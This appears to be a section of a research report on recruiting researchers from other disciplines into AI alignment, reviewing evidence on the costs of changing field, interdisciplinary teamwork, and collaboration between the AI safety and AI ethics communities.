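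Evidence from computing is less reassuring, though it comes from authors' own accounts. *Not real or too soft?* (2025) collected the experiences of researchers who had tried to publish interdisciplinary work in software engineering. They reported that reviewers called it irrelevant to the field or lacked the expertise to judge it. They advised focusing narrowly on what the work means for software engineering and choosing a lead author with expertise in the field of the journal or conference. That may get a paper accepted, but a psychologist who followed this advice in alignment would seldom lead a paper at a machine-learning conference. A few participants recommended becoming an established researcher first, which doesn't help people at the start of their careers.

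### Admission to a discipline

Universities also judge people, often through panels from a single discipline. *A New Take on the Categorical Imperative* (Fini, Jourdan and colleagues, 2023) studied Italy's national system for deciding who may become an associate or full professor. Each panel had five professors, and a candidate needed four votes. In 2012, panels in 174 disciplines judged 55,497 applications and approved 43% of them.

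Fini and colleagues measured how well each candidate matched the discipline by the share of their articles in journals where its senior professors also published. They measured past performance by adding up the impact factors of the journals in which the candidate's articles had appeared. (A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations to its recent articles.) Their model then predicted success rates for candidates one standard deviation below and above average performance:

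| | Weaker record | Stronger record |
|---|---|---|
| Poor match with the discipline | 21% | 38% |
| Good match with the discipline | 31% | 75% |

A stronger record helped both groups, but candidates with a poor match much less. The gap between the groups was 10 percentage points among weaker candidates and 37 among stronger ones. If panels had doubted multidisciplinary candidates only because their ability was hard to judge, a strong record should have narrowed the gap.

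Fini and colleagues argue that the panels were protecting their disciplines' boundaries. A successful outsider could gain influence and change what the discipline studies, while an unsuccessful one poses little threat. Their evidence is that, as performance rose, the gap widened more in small disciplines, in disciplines with their own journals, and where the panel's members were typical of the discipline.

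A simpler explanation is that panels gave little credit for work outside their subject. A poorly matched candidate with many prominent papers has published mostly in other fields, and a panel of astrophysicists might reasonably discount papers in biology. Fini and colleagues tested this by counting only articles in journals where the discipline's professors published. The gap still widened with performance, but the odds ratio that measures the widening fell from 1.35 to 1.09, where 1 would mean no widening. The two versions measure performance differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the drop suggests that relevance may explain a good part of the pattern. Fini and colleagues also could not rule out that panel members were wary of personal competitors.

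Their measure of match also doesn't distinguish someone who combines two disciplines from a specialist in one discipline who applies to another, because both get a low score. The findings are therefore stronger evidence that panels prefer people who publish in the discipline's journals than that panels penalise combining disciplines in itself.

Either reading points to the same risk for recruits to alignment. If an economist spent five years publishing at machine-learning conferences, their publication record would be a poor match for economics journals, and a panel of economists might give it little weight even if it were excellent. Italy's system was unusually formal, and hiring committees in other countries may be more flexible. But recruits who hope to return to their home discipline would probably be safer if they kept publishing some work in its journals.

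## What happens when researchers change field

Hill, Yin and colleagues found in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025) that the further researchers moved from their recent work, the less likely their new papers were to be among the most cited. This is probably the strongest general evidence against recruiting people from distant disciplines into alignment research, although it applies best to the first papers after a move.

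### Measuring a pivot

Hill and colleagues call a change of direction a pivot. They measure its size by comparing the journals that a new paper cites with those that its author cited over the previous three years:

$$\text{pivot} = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{r}_{\text{new}} \cdot \mathbf{r}_{\text{past}}}{\|\mathbf{r}_{\text{new}}\| \; \|\mathbf{r}_{\text{past}}\|}$$

Each $\mathbf{r}$ is a list of how often each journal appears in the references. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they contain the same journals in the same proportions and 0 if they have no journal in common. A pivot of 0 therefore means the same mix of journals as before, and a pivot of 1 means entirely new ones.

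Suppose an economist's recent papers contain ten references, eight to an economics journal and two to a statistics journal. The economist then writes an alignment paper that cites the economics journal once and a machine-learning journal nine times. Only the economics journal appears in both lists, so the top of the fraction is 8 × 1 = 8. Treated as vectors, the two lists have lengths √(8² + 2²) ≈ 8.25 and √(1² + 9²) ≈ 9.06, which multiply to about 74.7. The pivot is 1 − 8/74.7, or about 0.89. If the paper had cited the economics and machine-learning journals five times each, the pivot would have been about 0.31.

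A researcher who borrows an idea from another field usually has a much smaller pivot than one who moves to that field. For example, a machine-learning researcher who had cited only the machine-learning journal, and now cites it eight times and the economics journal twice, has a pivot of 0.03.

### The pivot penalty

Hill and colleagues applied the measure to 25.8 million papers published from 1970 to 2015. They averaged the pivots of each paper's authors, sorted the papers into 20 equal groups by pivot size, and counted how many in each group were among the 5% most cited in their field and year. In the group with the smallest pivots, 7.4% of papers were among the most cited. The share fell steadily as pivots grew, to 2.2% in the group with the largest.

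Part of this pivot penalty reflects which researchers pivot. In an earlier version of the study, *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (2024), Hill and colleagues compared each paper with others by the same researcher. Researchers' lowest-pivot papers were 2.1 percentage points more likely to have a high impact than the rest of their work, and their highest-pivot papers were 1.8 points less likely. This within-researcher gap is 3.9 points instead of 5.2, so lasting differences between researchers seem to account for about a quarter of the penalty.

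The penalty appeared in about 93% of fields and grew over time in 88% of them. Hill and colleagues also found that low-pivot papers were three to seven times as likely as high-pivot ones to pass the highest citation thresholds, from the top 10% to the top 0.1%, and that high-pivot papers were scarcest at the very top. These results conflict with some theories of creativity, which predict that moving to a new area leads to more failures but also more breakthroughs. They give funders little reason to expect that a few brilliant outsiders will make up for many disappointing ones.

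Unpublished work makes the picture worse. Of 1.07 million preprints from 2015 to 2018, nearly all of those with the smallest pivots became published articles within five years, compared with about two-thirds of those with the largest. If the same proportion held for research in general, only about 1.5% of manuscripts with the largest pivots would become high-impact papers. (The paper's supplement calls this a drop of about two-thirds from the rate for published papers, but it is a drop of about one third.)

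Most of these pivots are changes of topic within a discipline. To estimate the effect of changing discipline, Hill and colleagues looked at researchers who published in a field that was new to them, using 22 broad fields. These researchers' average pivot size rose from about 0.5 to about 0.7, which implies roughly a 40% lower chance of writing a high-impact paper. This figure is approximate because databases sometimes assign papers to the wrong field.

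### Reputation and expertise

Newcomers might do worse because readers in their new field don't know them. Hill and colleagues tested this by comparing papers that the same researcher had published in the same journal, where the audience should be similar. The penalty for changing field was 26% smaller than in a comparison across all of a researcher's journals, so reputation may explain some of it, but most of it remained. The test covers only accepted papers, so it cannot show whether a familiar name helped get them accepted.

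Inventors are less likely to know or care about a researcher's standing, but they too used high-pivot work less. According to the 2024 version, patents were 43% less likely to cite the papers with the largest pivots than those with the smallest.

The main alternative explanation is that newcomers lack expertise. Highly cited papers tend to rely on familiar combinations of sources and add a few unusual ones. Hill and colleagues examined which pairs of journals each paper cited and how often those pairs would occur by chance. High-pivot papers contained more unusual pairs but fewer familiar ones. This would make sense if newcomers had fresh ideas but did not know the field well enough to connect them to existing work. Growing specialisation could also explain why the penalty has increased, because a newcomer now has more to learn.

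The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it first appears. If a lack of conventional knowledge caused the penalty, the penalty should be much smaller among papers that draw on equally conventional combinations of journals. Among 2010 papers of middling conventionality, a full pivot was associated with a 10.1 percentage point lower chance of high impact. Adjusting for both conventionality and novelty gave a figure of 9.8 points. Pairs of journals may be too crude a measure of expertise, but the result doesn't support the advice of Dashun Wang, one of the study's leaders, who suggested in Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* that researchers anchor new work in the conventions of their old field or their new one.

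### Researchers who had a reason to move

Some researchers may pivot because their work is already going badly, so Hill and colleagues looked for outside events that pushed people into new areas. They used retractions, which give researchers who built on the retracted paper a reason to change direction even though they did nothing wrong. They compared people who had cited a paper that was later retracted with people who had similar publication records and had cited other papers from the same journal and year.

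Researchers who had cited a retracted paper more than once increased their pivots by 0.037 after the retraction, relative to the comparison group. Their chance of writing a high-impact paper fell by 0.7 percentage points. A smaller study of psychologists who had relied on findings that failed to replicate gave similar results.

The retractions are good evidence that being forced to change direction does harm, but they probably exaggerate the effect of pivoting, because a retraction could also hurt people by discrediting methods or results they still needed. If the whole decline came from the larger pivots, a full pivot would lower the chance of a high-impact paper by 19 percentage points, compared with about 4 in ordinary comparisons within a researcher's own work. Alignment recruits usually move by choice, so the smaller estimate is probably a better guide to their prospects.

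COVID-19 is a closer parallel to alignment, because it drew researchers to a new and urgent subject. By May 2020, 4.5% of new scientific papers were about it. One author who had modelled urban crime wrote about forecasting the spread of the disease, a pivot of 0.95. Another, who had studied coronaviruses in camels, wrote about isolating the new virus, a pivot of 0.18. The median pivot was 0.82 for COVID-19 papers and 0.60 for other papers that year, according to the 2024 version.

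The COVID-19 papers were too new to have many citations, so Hill and colleagues judged them by how often earlier papers in the same journals had achieved a high impact. COVID-19 papers appeared in better journals than other papers with similar pivots, but the journals got worse as pivots grew. The 45% of COVID-19 papers with the largest pivots did worse, on average, than non-COVID papers with median or smaller pivots. For many newcomers, the disadvantage of working in an unfamiliar field outweighed the benefit of working on a popular topic.

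The penalty was less widespread for COVID-19 research, appearing in 59.5% of the 111 fields with enough papers to test, compared with 89.5% of fields for other research in 2020. Some of the exceptions may be due to chance, because a field needed only 20 papers to be included. But newcomers may also be at less of a disadvantage when a subject has few established experts. That would help philosophers who work on alignment's conceptual foundations more than economists who want to improve reward models, since the economists would have to learn a large and fast-moving body of machine learning.

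### Career stage, co-authors and grants

Recruiting people early in their careers may not avoid the penalty. Hill and colleagues found the penalty even among productive researchers in their first three years of publishing. Across all researchers, it was only slightly larger for those with longer careers.

Other studies suggest that established researchers have less to lose by changing field. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* (2022) finds that when a researcher's work becomes one standard deviation more specialised, each paper receives about 25% more citations, but that this reward shrinks with experience. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (Zeng and colleagues, 2019) finds that highly productive scientists switched topics less than others during their first 12 years and more than others later. Neither result shows that waiting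 makes a move succeed. Productive senior scientists may switch more because they have the money and job security to try new things.

Larger teams and teams with new co-authors tended to produce higher-impact papers, but the penalty persisted in both, whether or not a paper acknowledged a grant. The penalty shrank only slightly when Hill and colleagues controlled for all these factors together, along with the authors' career stage and previous impact. Grants were rarer among papers with large pivots, which suggests that funders mostly pay people to continue their existing work.

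Pairing a recruit with an experienced alignment researcher may still help, despite these results. A new co-author in the study could come from any field, including the newcomer's old one. The measure also averages the pivots of a paper's authors, so adding people who already work in the new field lowers the paper's pivot. If the economist with a pivot of 0.89 wrote a paper with three machine-learning researchers whose pivots were each 0.10, the average would be 0.30. Wang told Physics World that he recommended this kind of pairing, along with protected time to explore new ideas. The study supports pairing indirectly at best, since it did not compare newcomers with and without such partners.

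### Problems with journals and citations

*Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025) summarises a review of the 2024 version for The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research. The reviewer praised the paper's data and breadth but questioned its use of journals instead of fields to measure pivots. An economist who switches from one set of economics journals to another can appear to have made a full pivot. Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis with 154 fields in place of about 40,000 journals and still found a penalty, so the use of journals affects the size of the penalty more than whether it exists.

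The problem is more serious for alignment. Publication databases treat each year's proceedings of a computing conference as a new journal, so machine-learning researchers who cite the latest NeurIPS papers instead of older ones seem to have changed direction. Hill and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the three largest fields without a penalty were all branches of computing, although larger branches of computing did show a penalty. Preprints could cause the opposite error, because the database records a preprint's server as its place of publication. A physicist who cited arXiv preprints about galaxies and then arXiv preprints about reward models might appear to have hardly moved. The database probably omits Alignment Forum posts altogether. The study also leaves out anyone with fewer than five papers, which would include many people who enter alignment from graduate school.

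The reviewer also pointed out that interdisciplinary papers are often cited late. But the pivot penalty was similar whether Hill and colleagues counted citations over two, five or ten years, so late citations are unlikely to explain most of it. The reviewer also raised changing journal preferences, which could help explain why the penalty has grown. If journals had come to favour specialised work, pivots could have become less rewarding without becoming harder.

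Another objection is that citations may miss much of a paper's value. Patents provide some evidence that the penalty isn't limited to academic attention. In the 2024 version, patents with the largest pivots were worth 29% less than those with the smallest, judging by how the company's share price moved when it received the patent. But a newcomer can help a field in ways that neither citations nor share prices measure. Physicists who moved into biology helped launch molecular biology, and psychologists who entered economics changed how it explains decisions. Because these are famous successes, they are weak evidence about the average newcomer, but they do show that a field can gain a great deal even if most people who move into it would have been cited more in their old field. In alignment, a philosopher whose only forum post led developers to change how they train models would count as a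 failure in these data.

### People who move and stay

For anyone planning to recruit, the study's most important gap is what happens after the first few papers. The measure looks back only three years, so a researcher who stays in a new field soon stops counting as a newcomer. If the economist in the example kept writing alignment papers with the same mix of references, the first would have a pivot of 0.89, the second 0.23 and the fourth 0.04. The score would fall more slowly for someone with a longer publication record. This decline doesn't show whether the impact of the work recovers as quickly. Hill and colleagues leave open whether someone whose first pivot fails should give up or keep building expertise in the new area. Wang told Physics World that changing direction puts researchers at a disadvantage "at least initially".

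Doctoral students who change subject provide some evidence, because they commit to the new field for years. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) examines 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at a large US public university from 2013 to 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's previous degree was in a different subject from the programme. The researchers measured the distance between the two subjects by comparing the words in research abstracts from each.

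Applicants who had made an average change of subject were 0.80 percentage points less likely to be admitted than similar applicants who had not changed, against an overall admission rate of 15.0%. Once enrolled, they graduated at a rate about 11% lower at any given time. But Xiang, David and colleagues found no clear difference in how many papers they published or how many citations they received. Students who had changed subject also did not produce more of the most successful work.

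This result is more encouraging than those for established researchers, possibly because doctoral training gives newcomers the expertise they lack. If so, teaching recruits properly would reduce the penalty for changing field. Fellowships and other retraining programmes attempt a shorter version of this training. But admissions favoured people who stayed in their subject, so the students who changed subject and still got in may have been unusually strong. Xiang, David and colleagues warn that the real penalty is probably larger than it appears. The average change of subject was also smaller than a move from psychology to neuroscience.

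Contacts in the new field may help. The penalty for changing subject was about four times as large for applicants without a recommendation from someone in that field as for those with one. The difference was not statistically significant on the main measure of distance, but it was on two others. A short project with an alignment researcher might similarly help someone leaving economics or philosophy before they apply for a permanent role.

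### Paying scientists to move

If changing direction lowers the impact of their work, scientists are likely to be reluctant to do it. Xiang, David and colleagues cite *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) as evidence that scientists avoid large pivots even when substantial grants are available for a particular topic. High-pivot papers rarely have grant support, which is consistent with this reluctance but could also mean that funders reject such work.

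Persuading a researcher to move into alignment costs a funder more than a salary during the grant. An established economist, for example, may also want compensation for writing less influential papers and for the risk of being unable to return to economics. Redirecting a researcher whose work is already close to alignment should therefore cost less than redirecting an equally able specialist from a distant field. People who already worry about advanced AI may also need less persuading than scientists in general.

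### Whether AI tools make moving easier

AI tools can explain unfamiliar literature and write code, so they might make it easier to change field. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) builds on a distinction by Agrawal and colleagues between two possible effects. AI opens a task when it lets non-specialists do it, such as social scientists who can now analyse data without much technical training. It closes a task when it mainly helps people who already have the expertise, as may happen in theoretical physics. In alignment, a psychologist might now be able to run experiments on a language model without an engineer, while mathematical work on AI agents might remain difficult for outsiders.

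Scientists have been changing fields more since 2022. In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) followed 775,323 scientists, most of them in biomedical research. The share who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4% in 2022 to 35.5% in 2025, which was 23% above what the earlier trend predicted. The average pivot, measured by field instead of journal, fell slightly between 2011 and 2022, then rose from 0.226 to 0.242. Most of the increase came from established scientists, while junior scientists' pivots hardly changed.

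Researchers whose papers showed more signs of AI-assisted writing moved further than others, and the gap widened after 2022. But they were already more adventurous before the tools became common, so AI may have helped people who wanted to move anyway. Zheng and colleagues call their results a correlation and note that the end of the pandemic and changes in funding could have contributed.

Other research on the same period is less consistent. *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (2026) reports that the link between AI-assisted writing and citing a broad range of fields weakened substantially after generative AI spread. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds that many long-running trends in scientific language, topics and collaboration did not change after 2022.

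AI tools may also change what newcomers learn from their colleagues. Bianchini and Coroama studied about 117,000 articles from the journal PLOS ONE and found that after the release of ChatGPT, each author took on a narrower range of tasks and shared fewer of them with co-authors. The change was concentrated in teams whose members had not worked together before. A recruit in such a team might contribute sooner, but would have fewer chances to learn a second discipline by working with people trained in it.

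This does not show that the pivot penalty has shrunk, because Zheng and colleagues measured how far scientists moved, not how good the resulting work was. Their data also end in 2025, before the strongest current tools existed. Making it easier to change fields would not necessarily strengthen the case for recruiting from other disciplines. Among the scientists with the most AI-assisted writing, the range of fields in a person's papers depended less on the range of fields among their collaborators. If that pattern extends to alignment, the same tools that help an economist learn machine learning could help a machine-learning researcher use economics without working with an economist.

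## How well mixed teams work together, and how connected alignment research is

Studies of US research projects suggest that spreading a project across several universities does more harm than mixing disciplines. How often alignment researchers work across disciplines is less clear, because the main maps of the field group people by the problems they study rather than the subjects they trained in.

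### What counts as integration

Integration means combining different disciplines' concepts and methods into one result. *A framework for creating effective team integration in interdisciplinary research* (Cuddy) treats it as a core process of teamwork that produces more than the sum of its parts. For example, a psychologist and an engineer integrate their work when they design an experiment together, but not when they each write a chapter of a report.

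Researchers from different disciplines can share a workplace (co-location) or credit for a paper (co-authorship) without integrating their work. For example, a philosopher can spend a year at an AI laboratory without affecting anyone's experiments, and an economist credited as a co-author may have written only the introduction.

Integration may also happen in smaller groups than organisers expect. i2Insights' *Setting up your team for knowledge integration* describes a project on salt pollution in fresh water that combined nine disciplines with a group of 42 local experts. When its leaders reviewed the first two years, they found that integrative insights came from intense discussion in small groups or from one member's reflection, not from discussions among the whole team. This is one project's assessment of itself, but it suggests that a large mixed workshop could be a poor substitute for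 two people who talk every week.

### Why mixed teams struggle

Members of a mixed team may use the same word to mean different things. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared research on AI safety with research on AI ethics, which focuses on harms such as discrimination. Both communities want AI systems to be explainable. Ethics researchers mainly want explanations that help people hold someone accountable when a system fails, whereas safety researchers want explanations that help prevent the failure. A team could therefore agree to build an "explainable" model without realizing that half its members expect a plain reason for a rejected loan and the other half expect a diagram of the model's internal circuits.

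The terms used to describe mixed teams also vary in meaning. The National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025) defines interdisciplinary research as work that blends or juxtaposes concepts from different disciplines. Stricter definitions require integration, so a funder and an applicant could agree on "interdisciplinary" work but expect different things.

Disciplines also disagree about what counts as good evidence. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the empirical standards of AI safety and AI ethics as almost entirely separate. Safety researchers attack a model to provoke failures, while ethics researchers audit the system in its social setting to find hidden biases. According to the National Academies, some scientists doubt that surveys and interviews are valid. A psychologist on an alignment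 team might therefore have to defend such methods before anyone considered the results.

Coordination takes time away from research. The organisation researchers Cummings and Kiesler point out in *Organization Theory and New Ways of Working in Science* that what one part of a scientific team does usually affects the rest. Discoveries can also change a project's goals halfway through, so members have to keep renegotiating who does what. This fits the finding by Leahey and colleagues that interdisciplinary scientists produce less, and that most of the loss seems to occur during the research itself.

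The last barrier is unequal status. Cummings and Kiesler observe that in almost all universities, interdisciplinary centres cannot hire permanent faculty and depend on temporary money, while disciplinary departments keep the power and the stable jobs. A philosopher at such a centre would need a philosophy department's approval for a permanent post, so might reasonably put that department's priorities first. There is less evidence on how status affects work within a team. Cummings and Kiesler leave open whether power differences between junior and senior researchers help or hinder learning.

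### Several disciplines or several universities

Cummings and Kiesler measured some of these costs in *Coordination and Success in Multidisciplinary Scientific Collaborations*, a study of 62 projects that one US National Science Foundation programme supported in 1998 and 1999. Projects whose lead researchers came from more disciplines reported as many positive outcomes as the others and did not appear to coordinate less well. Projects with lead researchers at more universities coordinated significantly less well and reported fewer positive outcomes. Meeting in person reduced this disadvantage somewhat.

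*Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007), a larger study, examined 491 NSF projects and their outcomes, such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. Projects did better when investigators clearly divided responsibility for tasks and passed knowledge to one another. Projects with more universities did less of this coordination and had fewer outcomes, and in the statistical model the lack of coordination accounted for that link. If that is right, a dispersed team could recover much of the loss by coordinating better, but the data cannot prove it because the study did not assign projects to coordinate more or less.

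Adding a second university makes a project much harder, partly for practical reasons. The National Research Council's *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015) lists differences in teaching schedules, technologies, and interpretations of the rules on human participants and on who owns an invention. One scientist told Cummings and Kiesler that accounting rules and legal barriers prevented a project from moving equipment between two of its universities. The rules on human participants would particularly affect the experiments with human judges that Irving and Askell wanted for alignment.

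The evidence that mixing disciplines is harmless is much weaker. A sample of 62 projects could easily miss a moderate harm, and the outcomes were self-reported. Cummings and Kiesler also found signs of harm among 3,911 pairs of collaborators from the larger study. According to the abstract in NESCent's reading list, *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, differences in discipline hurt collaboration between two people, as did distance, but both did less harm when the pair had worked together before. The results could both hold if a wider range of disciplines makes individual relationships harder but brings enough new knowledge to compensate.

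Successful projects may also have kept their disciplines separate. The outcomes in these studies do not show whether a project combined its disciplines, and a clear division of tasks was among the best predictors of success. A project in which psychologists and engineers worked and published separately could still have reported a lot of new knowledge. Dividing the work is often sensible. At the Sanger Centre, which sequenced part of the human genome, "at first everyone did everything", its director recalled, until the centre hired people with different skills and gave them different jobs. But managers can specify the work of sequencing a genome in advance. When a team doesn't yet know which parts of psychology matter for training a model, the psychologist and the engineer probably need to share more of the work.

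The safest lesson for an alignment programme is to put the economist and the machine-learning researcher in the same institution where possible, and to favour pairs who have already finished a small project together. Leahey and colleagues found that repeat co-authors lost less output, which supports favouring such pairs. The NSF studies covered university research, so they are only indirect evidence about partnerships with AI companies.

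### What the National Academies concluded

In a 2025 report, the National Academies reviewed a decade of further research on science teams and concluded that effective teams do not emerge naturally, and that coordinating, sharing information and managing conflict are key to how well they work. Teams also do better when members feel committed to the group, understand the task in the same way, and know who knows what.

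The report recommends practices for each stage of a project:

- When forming the team, leaders should work out which skills the task requires and help members develop a shared language.
- While planning, the team should write a charter and design the project together.
- During the research, it should hold regular reviews of what went well and badly.
- When applying the results, it should work with the people they affect and ask how far the findings generalise.

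The National Academies say only that these practices "offer the potential" to improve results if teams adapt them to their circumstances. That caution is justified because most of the evidence comes from studies of teams outside science. The report cites a study of more than 48,000 information technology workers at a company in India. The average quality of the ideas they submitted fell when they moved from the office to their homes, and the number of ideas fell when they later split their time between the two. The researchers suggested this was because people had fewer chance conversations. The study gives some support to co-location, but engineers suggesting improvements to their employer are doing very different work from philosophers and computer scientists trying to define a safe goal for an AI system.

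Few studies focus on science teams, and few of those studies are mid-sized or large. The National Academies blame a lack of funding and practical obstacles. Researchers need to follow a team for a long time, find hours when everyone is available, and persuade the whole team to take part. Scientists are often reluctant, and some distrust social science methods. The evidence on teamwork training for scientists is also inconclusive, because courses last anywhere from an hour to a semester and their organisers judge them by different standards or not at all.

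The report's introduction makes a stronger claim than this evidence supports. It cites a 2018 review to say that teams crossing disciplines, organisations or long distances are particularly effective. This groups three kinds of boundary together, but Cummings and Kiesler found that projects did worse as they spread over more universities. The citation studies also found that the advantage of mixing disciplines depends on how researchers measure the mixture and how long they wait before counting citations.

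The 2025 report recommends that funders require each team to have a plan to evaluate how members work together, what they produce, and how the project affects their skills and careers. An alignment funder that did this would learn things that publication counts can't show, such as whether a recruited psychologist helped design any experiments.

### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured collaboration between the AI safety and AI ethics research communities. The safety community studies how to make AI systems robust and keep them under control, including systems much more capable than today's. The ethics community studies fairness, accountability and the harm that existing systems do. Most alignment research falls within safety, though both communities care about whose values a system follows.

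The researchers began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety or ethics, published from 2020 to 2025. They searched these for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias", and found 11,831 papers that matched at least one term. They then used a language model to check the titles and abstracts of those papers and remove any whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442.

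Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the share of its matching terms that came from the safety list. They labeled the 2,874 papers that matched only safety terms as pure safety, the 2,959 that matched only ethics terms as pure ethics, and the remaining 609 as mixed. They combined the scores of each author's papers to label the author, then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking coauthors.

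The network's homophily, the share of collaborations that stay within one group, was 83.1%. If authors had collaborated at random, it would have been about 51%, judging by the published rates for each group. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the divide between safety and ethics is structural, not just a matter of public arguments.

The author labels probably exaggerate the divide. More than half of the authors in the network (51%) were mixed, but the published figures only add up with two groups, safety and ethics. For every link between the two groups, the group rates of 73.5% and 68.2% imply 2.77 links within safety and 2.14 within ethics. Links within a group are therefore 4.91 of every 5.91, or 83.1%, which is exactly the overall figure.

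Roytburg and Miller also cannot have left out the mixed authors. Every paper matches at least one term, and that term would count towards both authors' labels, so a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never have written a paper together. Without mixed authors, homophily would have been 100%. Roytburg and Miller probably assigned each mixed author to the side their papers leaned towards. Under that method, writing a paper together pushes two authors' scores in the same direction, so collaborators tend to get the same label partly because they collaborated. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels at random, but this does not correct for the problem.

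A second network, which links papers that share an author, avoids the problem because each paper's label depends only on its own text. Its homophily was 71.2%, compared with about 52% for random links. Roytburg and Miller say this is lower than the first network's figure because a few authors write in both areas, but it could also be lower because the labelling no longer inflates it. Even 71.2% partly reflects researchers' tendency to write several papers on one subject.

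### Whether a few people hold the field together

Roytburg and Miller also report that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics, and they conclude that these connections are fragile. The figure actually comes from an analysis of authors. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers, and counted how many chains ran through the authors with the most collaborators. They repeated this after shuffling the safety and ethics labels at random:

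| | Actual labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chains that pass through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Chains that pass through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five links of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

Well-connected authors lie on almost as many co-authorship chains between two arbitrary groups as between safety and ethics. Removing the 100 best-connected authors badly damaged the links between safety and ethics, but it also badly damaged the links between groups when authors were labeled at random. The concentration of links in a few authors is therefore mostly a feature of the whole network, in which a few prolific people collaborate with many others.

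The last row is better evidence of separation, since fewer safety-ethics pairs of researchers are within reach of each other than chance would predict, but the gap is modest. Two ethics researchers were less likely to be within five links of each other (15.0%) than a safety researcher and an ethics researcher were. At seven links, the difference between within-community and cross-community pairs was no longer statistically significant.

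If the divide is real but moderate, disagreement about priorities may explain part of it. Roytburg and Miller describe two recurring complaints. Critics of AI safety argue that attention to speculative catastrophes takes money and talent away from people AI already harms. Critics of AI ethics argue that recommendations such as "inclusivity" are too vague for engineers to build into a model. The problem in the second complaint is similar to that of putting political theory into formal terms, and someone trained in both subjects might help. More contact between the communities would probably do less to settle the first complaint, which is partly a disagreement about what matters most.

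### Problems that safety and ethics share

Researchers who seldom write together can still work on the same problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,770 papers from the two main ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers. Safety has no equivalent conference of its own, so they extended an earlier collection with papers from 35 research organisations and from individual researchers. Unlike Roytburg and Miller, they included safety papers that weren't peer reviewed, though not blog posts.

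One of the two researchers read the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three risks and up to three ways of reducing risk. To find overlaps, the same person also sorted the papers using a combined list, so that an ethics paper could receive a category devised for safety and vice versa. Seven kinds of risk appeared in both collections:

- models that people cannot interpret
- badly specified requirements
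- unreliable benchmarks
- weak governance
- a lack of transparency about data
- data that changes after training
- malicious use

The overlap in methods matters more for alignment. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI safety and AI ethics researchers both try to learn what people value and build it into AI systems. Safety researchers infer values from people's behaviour or use RLHF, while ethics researchers have developed ways to draw out diverse values. In the ethics papers, researchers also often involved the people a system affects in its design, an approach almost absent from the safety papers. Alignment researchers who want preferences from a wider range of people might find useful methods in AI ethics research.

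The text of the two collections has grown more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more similar. The categories also reflect one person's reading of abstracts, and broad categories make overlap easier to find. For example, a paper on keeping a loan model fair when its applicants change and a paper on whether a robot still works in new surroundings both concern changing data, but the solution to one problem may not help with the other.

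Shared problems also don't show that the communities learn from each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a pattern they call compartmentalised coexistence, in which two groups attend the same conferences or divide up a project without discussing how their parts fit together. One community can then rediscover what the other already knows. Neither a co-authorship network nor a map of topics would reliably detect this pattern.

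### Why these maps say little about disciplines

Safety and ethics are research communities that each contain several disciplines. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to philosophers. In their network, a paper on reward hacking by a philosopher and an engineer would count as collaboration within safety, while a paper by two computer scientists combining their work on robustness and fairness would count as a bridge between communities. High homophily is therefore compatible with a great deal of interdisciplinary work inside each community, or with almost none.

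The keywords add further uncertainty. The safety list includes general terms such as "testing" and "validation", and "AI transparency" is a safety term while "transparency" is an ethics term. When Roytburg and Miller tried their keywords on 225 papers they had sorted by hand, the safety terms matched 41% of the non-safety papers, and the ethics terms matched 56% of the non-ethics papers. The language model removed irrelevant papers, but the keywords still determined whether a paper counted as safety or ethics. Random labelling errors would make the communities look less separate than they are, which works against the bias from labelling co-authors together, so the net effect is unclear.

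The publications these studies leave out matter more for some disciplines than for others. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints and journals, and neither study covers the Alignment Forum, where theoretical work tends to appear. A philosopher who published in philosophy journals and on the forum could influence alignment research without appearing in either map.

Neither study counts which outside disciplines alignment papers cite. Nor does an older survey, *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), which counted publications up to 2019 by topic, journal and keyword. Juric and colleagues noted that much of the field's work appeared only as preprints or blog posts, which makes researchers more likely to repeat each other's work. The closest evidence on disciplines is still the finding that teams made up only of computer scientists dominate technical AI research with social aims, a category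 much broader than alignment.

A direct study would collect alignment papers and forum posts, record each author's field of training, and sort the references by discipline. Researchers often cite outside sources only in passing, so the study would also have to include reading a sample to check whether the borrowed idea had changed the method or the result.

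## Philosophers in alignment research

Philosophers helped found alignment research. In 2012 Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, set out two ideas behind many later worries about AI. The orthogonality thesis holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, so greater intelligence would not make it benevolent. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, are useful for almost any final goal. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) credits the second idea to both Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Askell, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 request for social scientists, is also a philosopher.

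Recruiting philosophers has therefore meant bringing in academics who had mostly worked on other subjects.

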